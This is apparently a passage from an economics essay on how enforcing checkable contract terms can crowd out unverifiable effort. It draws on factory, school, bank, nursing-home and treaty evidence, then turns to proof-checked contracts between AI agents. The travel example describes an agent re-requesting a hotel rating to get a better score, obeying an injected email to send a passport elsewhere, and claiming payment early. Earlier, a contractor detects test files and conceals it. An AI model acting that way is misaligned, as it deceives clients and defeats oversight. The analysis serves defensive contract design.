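Most cases probably lie between these two. If we subtract a further k·x₁x₂ from the separate-risk payoff, with k between 0 and 1, the contractor chooses x₁ = x₂ = 1/(1 + k) before x₁ is blocked and x₂ = 1 afterwards. The contractor therefore replaces a fraction k of the blocked cheating with the other kind. With k = 0.5, both start at 0.67, and blocking x₁ raises x₂ by 0.33.

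Total cheating never rises in this example, but the harm to the client can. If a unit of skimping harms the client three times as much as a unit of model-swapping, blocking the swaps leaves the client worse off whenever k exceeds one third.

A negative k means that one form of cheating makes the other more worthwhile. For example, a contractor that writes code to recognise the test files then has a reason to leave this out of its handover note. With k = −0.5, the contractor chooses a level of 2 for each form of cheating, and blocking the first reduces the second to 1.

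### What a contract does to trust

So far each job has stood alone. Suppose instead that the client and the contractor deal with each other every month. The contractor promises to take care over the untested records, and the client promises a bonus for it. No program can check either promise, but each side can see whether the other has kept its word. If either side breaks its promise, neither trusts the other again.

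While both keep their promises, each gains 4 a month. Without an enforceable contract, a party that cheats gains an extra 3 once, and the relationship then breaks down and pays 0. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next month. It is lower when a party is impatient, or when the dealings are likely to end soon. A stream of 1 a month starting next month is worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

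3 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 3/7.

Now let the escrow program enforce the deadline, the tests and the basic fee. There is less left to cheat on, so the one-time gain falls from 3 to 1. But a breakdown is also less painful. Two parties that no longer trust each other can go on trading under the formal contract alone, which pays each of them some amount F a month. The condition becomes

1 ≤ (4 − F)·δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/(5 − F).

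The required patience falls to 1/3 if F is 2 and rises to 2/3 if F is 3.5. The contract makes trust easier to sustain only if F is below 8/3.

With F = 3.5 and δ = 0.5, the two parties would have kept all their promises without the contract. With it, the contractor stops taking care and the client stops paying for that care, so each gets 3.5 instead of 4. This is diversion because enforcement caused the extra defection, even though the contractor hasn't moved effort from one task to another. With F = 2 and δ = 0.4, the contract has the opposite effect and makes it worthwhile to keep the promises it doesn't cover. At δ = 0.2, for either value of F, the parties break the unverifiable promises with or without a contract, so all of that defection is residual.

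The possible loss here is smaller than the possible gain. When a contract destroys trust, each party loses 4 − F a month. This happens only if F is above 8/3, so the loss is always less than 4/3. Two parties that did not trust each other before the contract would each gain F a month from it.

Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Contracts*, proved a general version for a principal and an agent who both see everything the agent does, while a court can verify only part of it. Cooperation survives if what the agent saves by cheating is no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the difference between the surplus from full cooperation and the surplus from the formal contract alone. Making another part of the job enforceable can reduce both the agent's gain from cheating and this difference in surplus. If the formal contract would not be worth having on its own, the parties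 would still separate after a breach, so the punishment is unchanged and the contract can only help. The contract does harm when it would work nearly as well alone as full cooperation does and the agent had little to gain from cheating on the actions it covers.

Two parties who foresee this might decide not to sign. That doesn't help, because they could still sign after a breach, and knowing this softens the punishment in advance. They then face the full temptation of 3 together with the comfortable fallback of F:

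| Situation | One-time gain from cheating | Monthly payoff after a breakdown | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract possible | 3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Contract signed, F = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Contract signed, F = 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Contract available but unsigned, F = 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Contract available but unsigned, F = 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.86 |

The mere availability of enforcement can thus do damage. Schmidt and Schnitzer find a similar effect when a formal contract could cover the entire job at some cost. An informal agreement then survives only if the formal contract is expensive enough, so they conclude that the parties may have to pay for a contract they would otherwise have done without. This becomes more likely as enforcement gets cheaper.

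All of this depends on people being willing to sign a contract with someone who has just cheated them. Schmidt and Schnitzer assume they are, since both sides gain from it. If the injured party refuses any further dealings and the cheater can't find an equally good partner elsewhere, F is 0 and the contract lowers the required patience to 1/5.

### Formal and informal bonuses

The same tension appears when the firm is the one tempted to cheat. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) model a worker whose real contribution both sides can see but no court can verify. The contribution is either 1 or 0, and the worker's effort a is the probability that it is 1. The firm can promise an informal bonus b for a contribution of 1, but its only reason to pay is to protect its reputation. It can also offer an enforceable bonus β based on an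 objective measure, which is either 1 or 0.

The score is flawed in the same way as in Baker's 1992 model. The probability of a good score is μa, where a is the worker's effort and μ averages 1 but varies from day to day. Only the worker knows the value of μ before choosing how hard to work. The variance of μ measures how distorted the score is. If effort costs the worker γa², the best formal bonus when used on its own is 1/(1 + var μ), so the firm should pay a smaller bonus when the score is more distorted.

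When the firm uses both bonuses, it keeps its informal promise only if the profit it would lose in future is worth at least b today. If r is the firm's discount rate (the interest-rate version of impatience, so δ = 1/(1 + r)), the condition is

profit with both bonuses − profit after breaking the promise ≥ r·b.

After a broken promise, the firm falls back on the formal bonus if it can make a profit from that alone. Otherwise, it shuts down and earns nothing.

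To illustrate the results, Baker and colleagues set r at 8%, γ at 3 and the worker's outside wage at 0.02. A rate of 8% need not mean great impatience. By their formula for a relationship that may end, interest of 1% per period and a 6.5% chance that each period is the last come to about the same thing. Their equations then give the following bonuses and profits:

| Variance of μ | Formal bonus (β) | Informal bonus (b) | Firm's profit per period |
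|---|---|---|---|
| No objective measure | none | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.057 |
| 3.17 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 0 (perfect measure) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.063 |

When the measure's variance is above 19/6, or about 3.17, the firm would lose money using the formal bonus alone, so it needs the worker's trust to stay in business. A better measure makes the relationship more valuable, which lets the firm credibly promise a larger informal bonus. Below 19/6, the firm could break its promise and still profit from the formal bonus alone. Each further improvement in the measure makes breaking the promise less costly, and below 12/13 the worker cannot believe any informal promise.

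The profit column shows that the firm's profit falls by half as the variance falls from 3.17 to 1, even though the measure gets much better. The worker's pay now depends mostly on the score, so the worker works hard on days when effort raises the score and holds back on days when it only benefits the firm. The firm would prefer to commit to the old informal bonus, but it can't. Profit exceeds its earlier peak only when the measure is almost perfect.

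This suggests that a moderately good test suite may be the most dangerous kind for the sales-data contract. A client with poor tests depends on the contractor's care, so it has a strong reason to pay the bonus it promised. Once the tests are good enough for the client to manage without that care, it loses that reason, and the contractor can no longer rely on the promise.

If its discount rate is low enough, the firm can credibly promise the ideal informal bonus of 1 and hardly needs the formal one. But when the measure is nearly perfect, even a very patient firm cannot credibly promise that bonus. Baker and colleagues also allow that a firm that has broken its word may be unable to fall back on formal pay, since formal pay can require trust too. Workers on piece rates, for example, have to trust the firm not to raise the target later. The results are then the same as for a firm that would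 have to shut down, and a better measure supports trust.

Some firms combine formal and informal contracts. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, workers earn piece rates, but about half their pay in a typical year comes from a bonus based on managers' judgment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In the published version of their paper, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) add that a formal and an informal contract can be profitable together even when neither would be profitable alone.

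There is little evidence on which effect dominates in practice. The review *On the determinants and consequences of informal contracting* found support for most of the theory's predictions, but no clear evidence yet on whether formal and informal contracts are substitutes or complements.

### Leaving checkable terms out

If enforcing one term can weaken another, the parties may do better to leave some checkable terms out of the contract. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that this is often the best choice when some aspects of performance are unverifiable. A party with some freedom of action can use it to respond to things a court cannot see.

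In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) illustrate the idea with a buyer and seller who fix the price but leave the quantity open. The seller then has a reason to supply good quality if the buyer wants more of a better product.

Suppose the client pays the contractor 3 for each shop whose records it converts, and each shop costs the contractor 1. Building the program carefully costs a further 8. If the number of shops is left open, the client will order 10 after seeing careful work and only 4 after seeing careless work. The contractor earns 10 × 2 − 8 = 12 with care and 4 × 2 = 8 without it, so it takes care. If the contract instead fixes the number at 10, a term that can be checked, the contractor still earns 12 with care but 10 × 2 = 20 without it. It then has no reason to take care, and the client is committed to 10 shops even if the work is careless.

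This requires the client to see the quality before it decides how much to order, so it might work for tangled code but not for a flaw that only the contractor knows about. The client must also prefer to order less after bad work. Here it does, so the threat is credible even if the two never meet again. When the response would leave the client worse off, as paying a bonus does, the parties need repeated dealings to make it credible. But a client that is free to cut its order after bad work can also threaten to cut it after good work, in the hope of a discount.

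Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, tested a version of this in the laboratory. Buyers offered sellers contracts for a good that could vary in quality, and could leave quality out of the contract. When a computer could enforce any quality level, 81% of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half of trades reached the ideal quality. In other sessions the computer could enforce only some quality levels, much as a court might be able to tell a defective product from a sound one but not grade the sound ones. With an 80% chance of another round, about 65% of trades left out even the quality levels the computer would have enforced for free. With a 50% chance, most trades again used complete contracts.

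The reversal at 50% is good evidence that people were relying on future dealings. The limits on buyers' promises also matched the theory. Sellers tended to reject contracts with bonuses too large to be credible, and they were right on average, since buyers tended not to pay them. But the experiment had only one dimension of quality, which the computer could verify coarsely. It therefore shows people giving up weak enforcement of a term to get more of that same term, and is weaker evidence on whether enforcing one duty harms another. Erkal and colleagues also point to an experiment by Sloof and Sonnemans with a quite different design, in which weaker formal contracts again supported stronger informal ones.

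Missing clauses in real contracts are weaker evidence, because they have other explanations. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart propose that a clause for one situation gives people something to argue about in another. Suppose a contract sets the charge for one kind of extra work and a different kind becomes necessary. Each side may treat whichever existing clause favours it as the fair comparison. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to may then retaliate by following the letter of the contract but neglecting its spirit, which Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart call shading. Shading also harms the unverifiable terms, but it comes from resentment, so it could happen even where neither competing tasks nor a comfortable fallback would cause trouble.

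### When enforcement diverts, does nothing or helps

The table lists the cases where one party's choices can be traced with numbers. The figures for minimums are units of care, and those for prohibitions are units of the cheating that remains possible.

| What the parties enforce | Condition | Effect on the unverifiable terms |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum | It is below what the contractor already does | None |
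| A minimum | Tasks are substitutes and the contractor takes some care willingly | Diverts: care falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| A minimum | Tasks are substitutes and all work is a burden | None: care was zero already |
| A minimum | Tasks are complements | Helps: care rises from 2 to 2.33 |
| A ban on one form of cheating | The forms are alternatives | Diverts: the other form rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| A ban on one form of cheating | Each form has its own separate risk | None: the other form stays at 1 |
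| A ban on one form of cheating | Each form makes the other more worthwhile | Helps: the other form falls from 2 to 1 |
| Part of a repeated exchange | F is above 8/3, and δ is at least 3/7 but below 1/(5 − F) | Diverts: both sides stop keeping their informal promises |
| Part of a repeated exchange | F is below 8/3, and δ is at least 1/(5 − F) but below 3/7 | Helps: both sides start keeping them |
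| Part of a repeated exchange | δ is above both thresholds or below both | None |
| A fixed quantity | The buyer would have ordered less after seeing poor quality | Diverts: the seller stops taking care |

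## Evidence from workers, public services and treaties

Economists have looked for diversion in factories, schools, banks and nursing homes, and have found it in some places but not others. The Holmström-Milgrom model allows for this, since it predicts diversion only when the tasks compete for effort, the agent was willingly doing some of the unrewarded task, and nobody who sees the neglect can punish it. Researchers have rarely measured these conditions directly, so they are often guessing when they use them to explain a result.

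### Faster work and more defects

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest case of diversion. The researchers worked with five factories in Fujian province, China, that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded how many pieces each worker finished, but they inspected at most 5% of the pieces and kept no record of who had made them, so careless workers were unlikely to be penalized. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every piece and traced each defect to the worker responsible.

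Sessions typically ran for three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every piece above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay. The 126 workers did not know they were in an experiment. The design therefore compares the same people with and without the incentive. It also includes a hidden check that has no effect on their pay.

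Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%. The second figure needs care because workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm. Hong and colleagues therefore added a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logs, which makes going from no defects to one in a thousand count as an enormous rise. Without logs, the average defect rate rose by a third, from 1.2% of all possible defects without the bonus to 1.6% with it, which falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues report that the defect rate still rises when they add a different number or use the plain rates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

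Working faster may lead to more mistakes, whatever the reason for the speed. The encouraging letter partly tests this. It raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in defects when they compared each worker with her own baseline. Workers could evidently speed up somewhat without becoming careless, but the test is only partial because the bonus raised output a good deal more than the letter did.

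The workers still produced more with the bonus than without it, even after defective work was subtracted. It is less clear whether the factories would have profited, since the bonus was worth 40% of pay but raised output by only 16%, and Hong and colleagues did not study profits.

Most of the effect came from the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage. There the bonus raised output by 29%, and defects rose by 97% on the logarithmic scale. In the two factories that already paid piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not rise significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report that quality fell by a statistically significant amount only for workers on flat wages.

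This doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. Workers on piece rates may have been cutting corners before the experiment, so their baseline could already include the diversion. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already working nearly as fast as they could. Their model also predicts a smaller response from workers on piece rates, but only because they assume that the marginal cost of effort rises at an increasing rate. In the sales-data example, where it rises at a constant rate, raising the piece rate from 0.5 to 1 diverts as much care as raising it from 0 to 0.5. The factories also chose their own pay systems, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways.

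### Who can see the neglected work

Earlier research was mixed. Hong and colleagues list five studies of existing records that gave the theory some support, but also four field experiments in which stronger or more prominent pay for quantity left quality about the same. Such counts can depend on which version of a paper is cited. One of the four is an experiment with farm workers by Englmaier, Roider and Sunde. Hong and colleagues cite a 2014 version that found no significant effect on quality, while Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, cite a 2016 version that found a negative effect.

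Hong and colleagues think that many of these studies found little diversion because the workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even though it did not affect their pay. Hossain and List had earlier found no loss of quality in a similar experiment at one of the same Fujian factories, using tasks whose quality managers could observe. In Lazear's well-known study of piece rates, workers who fitted car windshields had to replace any faulty ones at their own cost, so quality was close to an enforced term.

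When an employer can see quality, a careless worker risks losing future work, even if pay does not depend on quality. The workers in Hong and colleagues' experiment ran no such risk, because as far as they knew, nobody could trace a defect to them.

In an experiment, Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* for submitting their reports before a deadline. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the results, the referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. The same referees' reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. A shorter report is not always worse, but the pattern is what one would expect if people neglect work that nobody can trace to them.

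This explanation is partly a guess, because Hong and colleagues did not vary whether managers could see quality in their own experiment. They compared their results with an earlier experiment on different tasks, and something else about those tasks may have made speed and care easier to combine.

Beliefs about monitoring might even reverse the effect. In an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and three co-authors, workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage. According to Manthei and Sliwka, the four argue that workers can infer something about an employer's ability to monitor them from its choice of pay scheme. A worker might assume, for instance, that an employer would pay by the piece only if it could detect poor work.

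Gratitude could produce the same result. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Hossain and Li in which workers did better work in return for a high piece rate, although quality did not affect their income. Which explanation is right matters because workers who are careful only out of a mistaken belief that someone is checking will presumably stop once they learn otherwise, whereas grateful workers may continue.

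### Whether there was goodwill to lose

A laboratory experiment can seem to match the theory closely and still leave it unclear how much of the neglect is residual. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) had students in Munich play principals and agents for ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each round. The agent chose an effort between 1 and 10 on each of two tasks, and the principal earned ten times the product of the two efforts. Twelve units of effort therefore earned the principal 360 tokens if the agent split them evenly, but only 270 if the agent put nine into one task and three into the other.

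Both players saw the effort on both tasks, but a contract could refer only to effort on task 1. The principal could offer either a wage plus a piece rate for task 1, or a wage plus an unenforceable bonus for good work on both tasks.

| | Piece rate for task 1 | Voluntary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Offers, out of 330 | 63 | 267 |
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| How agents divided it | 8.95 on task 1, 2.75 on task 2 | Almost evenly |
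| Principal's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Agents worked about equally hard under both contracts, but those on the piece rate put most of their effort into task 1. By the last two rounds they were doing the bare minimum on task 2. The piece rate appears to have diverted about three units of effort from task 2.

However, Fehr and Schmidt compared the piece rate with a contract that offered the hope of a bonus, not with one that offered no incentive. An agent on a piece rate gained a reason to work on task 1 but also lost the hope of a bonus as a reason to work on task 2. Each unit of effort cost the agent 5 or 10 tokens, so without any incentive, an agent who cared only about money would have done the minimum on task 2. In a companion experiment with a single task, a contract that relied only on a generous fixed wage performed very poorly. Much of the neglect under the piece rate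 may therefore be residual defection. The principals also chose which contract to offer, so the two groups of contracts differed in other ways, including a higher average wage in the bonus contracts.

The experiment gives stronger evidence on informal promises. Principals paid larger bonuses to agents who worked harder, and about 25 tokens less for each unit of difference between the two efforts. They had no selfish reason to pay anything, because they would never meet the same agent again and nobody else learned what they had done. Fehr and Schmidt attribute the bonuses to fairness, but principals paid none in 45 of the 175 cases in which an agent put in ten or more units of effort.

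Schools in Kenya are a better example of existing neglect that continued. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) analysed a scheme that gave teachers prizes such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, if their school did well in the district exams. A Dutch charity offered the scheme for two years to 50 schools chosen at random from a group of 100. Pupils who missed an exam counted as having done very badly, so that teachers would not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

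By the second year, the schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the other schools. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. The schools also held more exam-preparation classes, but their teachers were no more likely to turn up for work or set homework, and their pupils did no better on a separate exam that didn't count towards the prizes.

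In the schools without prizes, unannounced visitors found teachers absent about 20% of the time. Headmasters had little to gain from confronting absent teachers, who had strong union protection. The prizes for exam results barely changed attendance, and the estimate for the second year rules out a fall of more than about five percentage points. Nearly all of the absence in the prize schools was therefore residual defection.

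The separate exam gives weaker evidence against diversion. The estimated effect on scores in the second year was close to zero, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 0.14 standard deviations. If the true effect was zero, the model allows at least two explanations. The teachers may have had little willing effort to divert, or the extra classes may not have competed with ordinary lessons, since teachers in the area generally held them in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. Glewwe and colleagues' results do not show which explanation is right.

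The prizes did encourage teachers to raise scores without teaching much more. Pupils in the scheme improved more on difficult multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, apparently because the preparation classes taught them never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered. This resembles the contractor who writes code to recognise the test files, though it is much less dishonest. According to Glewwe and colleagues, Koretz found that a teacher incentive scheme in Kentucky led to large gains on the test that determined the rewards but much smaller gains on another test.

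Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that, under a similar scheme in India, pupils also improved in subjects that did not count towards their teachers' pay. Teaching the rewarded subjects may have made the others easier to teach, which would make them effort complements. Less encouragingly, Glewwe and colleagues suggest that pupils may have picked up exam techniques that worked in any subject.

### Tasks that compete for the same hours

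Manthei and Sliwka studied a German bank whose branches sold loans, investment products, savings plans and credit cards. Some employees were more likely than others to face competing tasks. Each branch manager divided a bonus pool among the staff, and until mid-2003 managers had to judge each person's contribution themselves. From July, the managers of 23 branches could see how much profit each employee had earned on each product. The bank had chosen these branches at random from groups of similar ones, and the rest of its more than 250 branches carried on as before.

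Total profits in the 23 branches rose by about 2%. Profits rose by 18% on investment products and by 42% on savings plans, though the second estimate is very imprecise. Profits on loans, which brought in more than 90% of the total, did not change. Manthei and Sliwka argue that managers had always watched loans closely because loans mattered most, and that the new figures let managers see the minor products just as clearly, so employees had more to gain by selling those.

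The results differed with the size of the branch:

| Product | Branches with up to 6 full-time staff | Larger branches |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | −2.75% | +1.6%, not significant |
| Investment products | +28% | +15% |
| All products | −0.5%, not significant | +2.6% |

In small branches, the same employees sold every product, so time spent calling customers about investments left less time for customers who walked in to ask for a loan. Employees in larger branches tended to specialize, so encouraging one to sell more investments did not take time from another who sold loans. In the model's terms, the tasks were substitutes in small branches and closer to independent in large ones.

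The bank's experiment shows how easily people move effort between tasks when the rewards change. It does not test how people treat an unverifiable term, because loans were as measurable as the other products. The experiment also suggests that dividing the tasks between different people can prevent such shifts, but the evidence for this is weaker because the bank did not assign the division of labour at random and few of the 23 branches were small. Larger branches may also have gained more because employees who could previously rely on their colleagues' efforts now had to show results of their own.

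The employees also seem to have delayed some sales until the new system began. They heard about it two months in advance and immediately began to arrange about 11% more appointments with customers, but profits rose significantly only from July, when the individual figures began to count. Manthei and Sliwka suspect that some employees met customers in June and delayed the sale until July, much like Holmström's salesperson who pushes sales into the next month. A company representative told the researchers that this was possible, especially with investment products.

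### Report cards and inspections

Governments often check only part of what a public service provides. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied a policy that required public report cards on selected aspects of care in American nursing homes. After the policy began, the homes' scores improved on the reported aspects and worsened on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had reduced the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they shifted effort towards the reported aspects rather than simply cutting back. They had reason to do so, because customers became more responsive to the reported scores.

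This is good evidence of diversion for a study that relies on records. A general decline in care would have lowered both sets of scores, so it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. But Lu did not assign the report cards to homes at random, and another change around the same time might have harmed only the unreported aspects. An experiment like the one in Fujian can rule this out better than a comparison over time.

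Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes responded to the report cards as strongly as for-profit homes did. Their scores improved on the disclosed aspects of care and worsened on the less disclosed ones. The Holmström-Milgrom model can explain this, since an organisation that willingly puts effort into unrewarded work has more effort to divert. That explanation is speculative, because scores give little evidence of why a home changed its priorities.

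Nursing homes can also behave differently during an occasional inspection than they do the rest of the year. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on the main quality inspection of American nursing homes, reports that homes respond strongly to the inspection in several important respects, and that nearly all of these responses drop away as soon as it ends. The inspection ratings are therefore unlikely to show how good the care usually is, though they still help predict which homes are better than others.

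A gap in care between inspected and uninspected days can occur with or without diversion. Suppose a home would score 60 out of 100 every day if nobody inspected it. If it scores 80 during an inspection and 60 afterwards, the inspection has briefly improved care, and the poor care during the rest of the year is residual. If it scores 50 afterwards, perhaps because staff worked extra shifts during the inspection and are now taking time off, the inspection has diverted 10 points of care from other days. The home scores 80 during the inspection in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare ordinary days in homes that face inspections with ordinary days in similar homes that do not.

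### Warships after 1922

A comparison is even harder to find for an arms treaty, because there are few states and they react to one another. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Over the next decade or so, the five navies built dozens of cruisers, many close to the maximum size.

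This looks like the effect of prohibiting one weapon when rivals treat others as alternatives. But governments could count cruisers about as easily as battleships, and in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped cruisers too. The five governments had set no limit on their number in 1922 because they could not agree on one, so a country that built more cruisers was not breaking a promise. The case can show at most that competition moves to whatever an agreement leaves out.

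Even that is difficult to establish, because the navies had other reasons to build cruisers. Britain needed them to protect its trade routes, and during the First World War it had begun building some almost as large as the treaty later allowed. The American record also fits poorly with the idea that money simply moved from battleships to cruisers. The United States abandoned a large battleship programme under the treaty, but it did not begin building its first heavy cruiser until 1926. Other navies were already building theirs by then, which gave it a separate reason to do so.

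The treaty probably had a clearer effect on the design of cruisers than on their number. Once it allowed 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, a navy that built anything smaller risked meeting a stronger opponent, so the legal maximum tended to become the standard. The effect on numbers depends on what the five countries would have built without the treaty. They might have spent more on battleships and had less left for cruisers, or they might have cut both, since the cost of the naval race was one of their reasons for signing.

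## What proofs, attestation and tests establish between AI agents

Hong and colleagues could find the extra defects in the Fujian factories only by hiring people to examine every piece by hand. A client whose contractor is an AI agent can check work more cheaply, because the contractor acts through software and often delivers software. Programs can check each payment before it goes out, confirm which model wrote a reply, and run the delivered code on trial data. These checks make some terms verifiable, but they don't cover everything a client wants, and some checks use so many resources that the contractor has less left for doing the work carefully.

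### How a proof-carrying contract works

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in so much detail that a program can check every step. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is quick and doesn't require trusting whoever found it. In proof-carrying code, an idea from 1997, the supplier of a program attached a proof that it was safe, and the recipient's computer checked the proof before running the program. Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same idea to each action an AI agent takes.

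The client and the contractor first write their contract in a formal language. The contract's clauses must hold the whole time it runs, and its goal describes the finished job. The client puts the payment in escrow. If the contractor proves before the deadline that it has reached the goal, it receives the money. Otherwise, the client gets a refund. The contract also lists the tools the contractor may use, such as a payment service or an email account, with a model of everything each tool might do.

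The contractor works inside a program called the Airlock, which anyone may host. The Airlock holds the escrow and any sensitive documents, and the contractor can affect the outside world only by asking it to run a tool. Every request needs a proof, and the Airlock determines what must be proved, so the contractor can't substitute an easier statement. If the proof fails, the tool doesn't run, and the contractor receives an error message and can try something else.

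Roughly, the contractor has to prove the following:

The tool's model permits the call in every situation that is consistent with what the contractor can see and in which the clauses hold. In each of these situations, the clauses still hold after the call, whatever its outcome.

Suppose that 700 euros remain in a budget and the contractor wants to pay a bill of 650, on which the bank may charge a fee of up to 60. The Airlock blocks the payment, even if the fee would probably have been 5, because the total could reach 710. It would allow the payment if the fee could not exceed 40. The contractor must also prove that the tool's model permits the call. Without this condition, if the model listed no possible results for a call, the contractor could trivially prove the rest of the statement, because "every situation that the call could produce" would cover no situations.

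Prices and messages can change while the contractor prepares its proof. The proof must therefore allow for a stated number of the Airlock's control steps, during which the Airlock waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract.

The main theorem follows by induction. The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and every later step preserves them, so they hold until the contract closes. This argument doesn't depend on the contractor's motives or abilities, so it applies equally to a careless agent, one that secretly works for somebody else and one that follows instructions planted in an email. Ciliberto and colleagues have also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

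### The travel contract

Their main example is a family's AI agent that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agency's agent never commits more than 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, which judges each hotel from photos and reviews. Both sides choose the model at signing, and it serves as what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. The goal is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro escrow, separate from the travel budget, and refunds the escrow if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

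The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests another to try for a higher one, but the Airlock has recorded the first rating and returns it again. The agent then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books it for 900 euros.

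Next, the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. It tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to claim its fee while the visa is pending, and this fails too. When the visa arrives, the agent makes the same claim and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The Airlock never had to detect the conflict of interest or recognise the email as an attack.

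The contract binds the family too. Once the agency has proved that it reached the goal, the family can't withhold the 300 euros, even if the agency met every clause with as little care as possible. The client in *More is Less* encouraged care by ordering less after bad work, but automatic payment prevents that kind of response unless the contract allows it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem assumes nothing about the contractor's behaviour, but the full guarantee depends on seven assumptions about the rest of the system. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the Airlock must run as designed, and its control steps must respect the clauses. The contractor must have no way to act on the world except through the Airlock. The tool models must include everything that can happen while a tool runs. The Airlock's records must describe the world correctly, and the clauses must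 be enough to protect what the parties want protected.

Guaranteeing correct records can be difficult. For example, the Airlock may have recorded payments of 1,900 euros while a payment service charged more than it should have. In the design Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it, so the instruction still counts if the service never replies. But the design relies on the payment service to stay within the limit in each instruction.

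The parties also have to decide what a record means. If the hotel confirms a room and later cancels it, "the hotel confirmed this room" is still true, but "the hotel is holding this room" is not. A contract that pays for the confirmation may therefore leave the family without a room, through no fault of the agency.

The clauses limit what the contractor can do wrong, but they can't make it do the job. An agent that makes no requests breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip. A willing agent may also fail because it can't find a proof for a harmless action in time. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring how often agents find the proofs they need and at what total cost, but leave this to later work.

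If the agency's agent has a fixed token budget, searching for proofs leaves fewer tokens for comparing hotels. Enforcement can then make the agent compare hotels less carefully, even if the clauses themselves are easy to satisfy. A separate program that finds the proofs, or a library of proofs for routine payments, would reduce the number of tokens diverted from the comparison.

### The specification gap

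The specification gap is the difference between what a checked clause requires and what the parties wanted from it. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to Rome in May and a room in Oslo in June, and prove at every step that it had kept the contract. A better proof checker wouldn't help, because the proofs are valid. Before the parties sign, another AI agent might help by searching for absurd trips that the draft would allow.

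The hotel rating shows how hard such a gap can be to close. No formula defines a good hotel for a family, so the parties let a fixed AI model decide. But a hotel can write its description to get a high rating from that model. Recording the first rating prevents the agency from asking again until it gets the number it wants, but if a misleading description led to a wrong rating, the Airlock preserves the mistake. The parties can test the model on misleading descriptions before they sign, though Ciliberto and colleagues accept that checking the proofs cannot establish whether the model's judgments are right.

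Even a perfectly accurate rating leaves the agency some room to favour itself. Suppose two hotels cost the same, but one is rated 9 and pays the agency no commission, while the other is rated 7 and pays it 40 euros. The agency books the second. If it would have booked the Belvedere, rated 5, without the clause, the clause has gained the family two points. The family still loses two points compared with the better hotel, but that loss is residual defection because the clause did not cause it. Diversion would occur if the agency made up for the Belvedere's lost commission by choosing worse airport transfers, which no clause covers. As with other prohibitions, whether the agency does this depends on whether it treats the two ways of cheating as alternatives.

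For some jobs, a formal clause can state nearly everything the client wants. For example, a program has sorted a list correctly if the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. Most of what a client wants from a travel agent or a programmer is harder to state formally.

### Attestation

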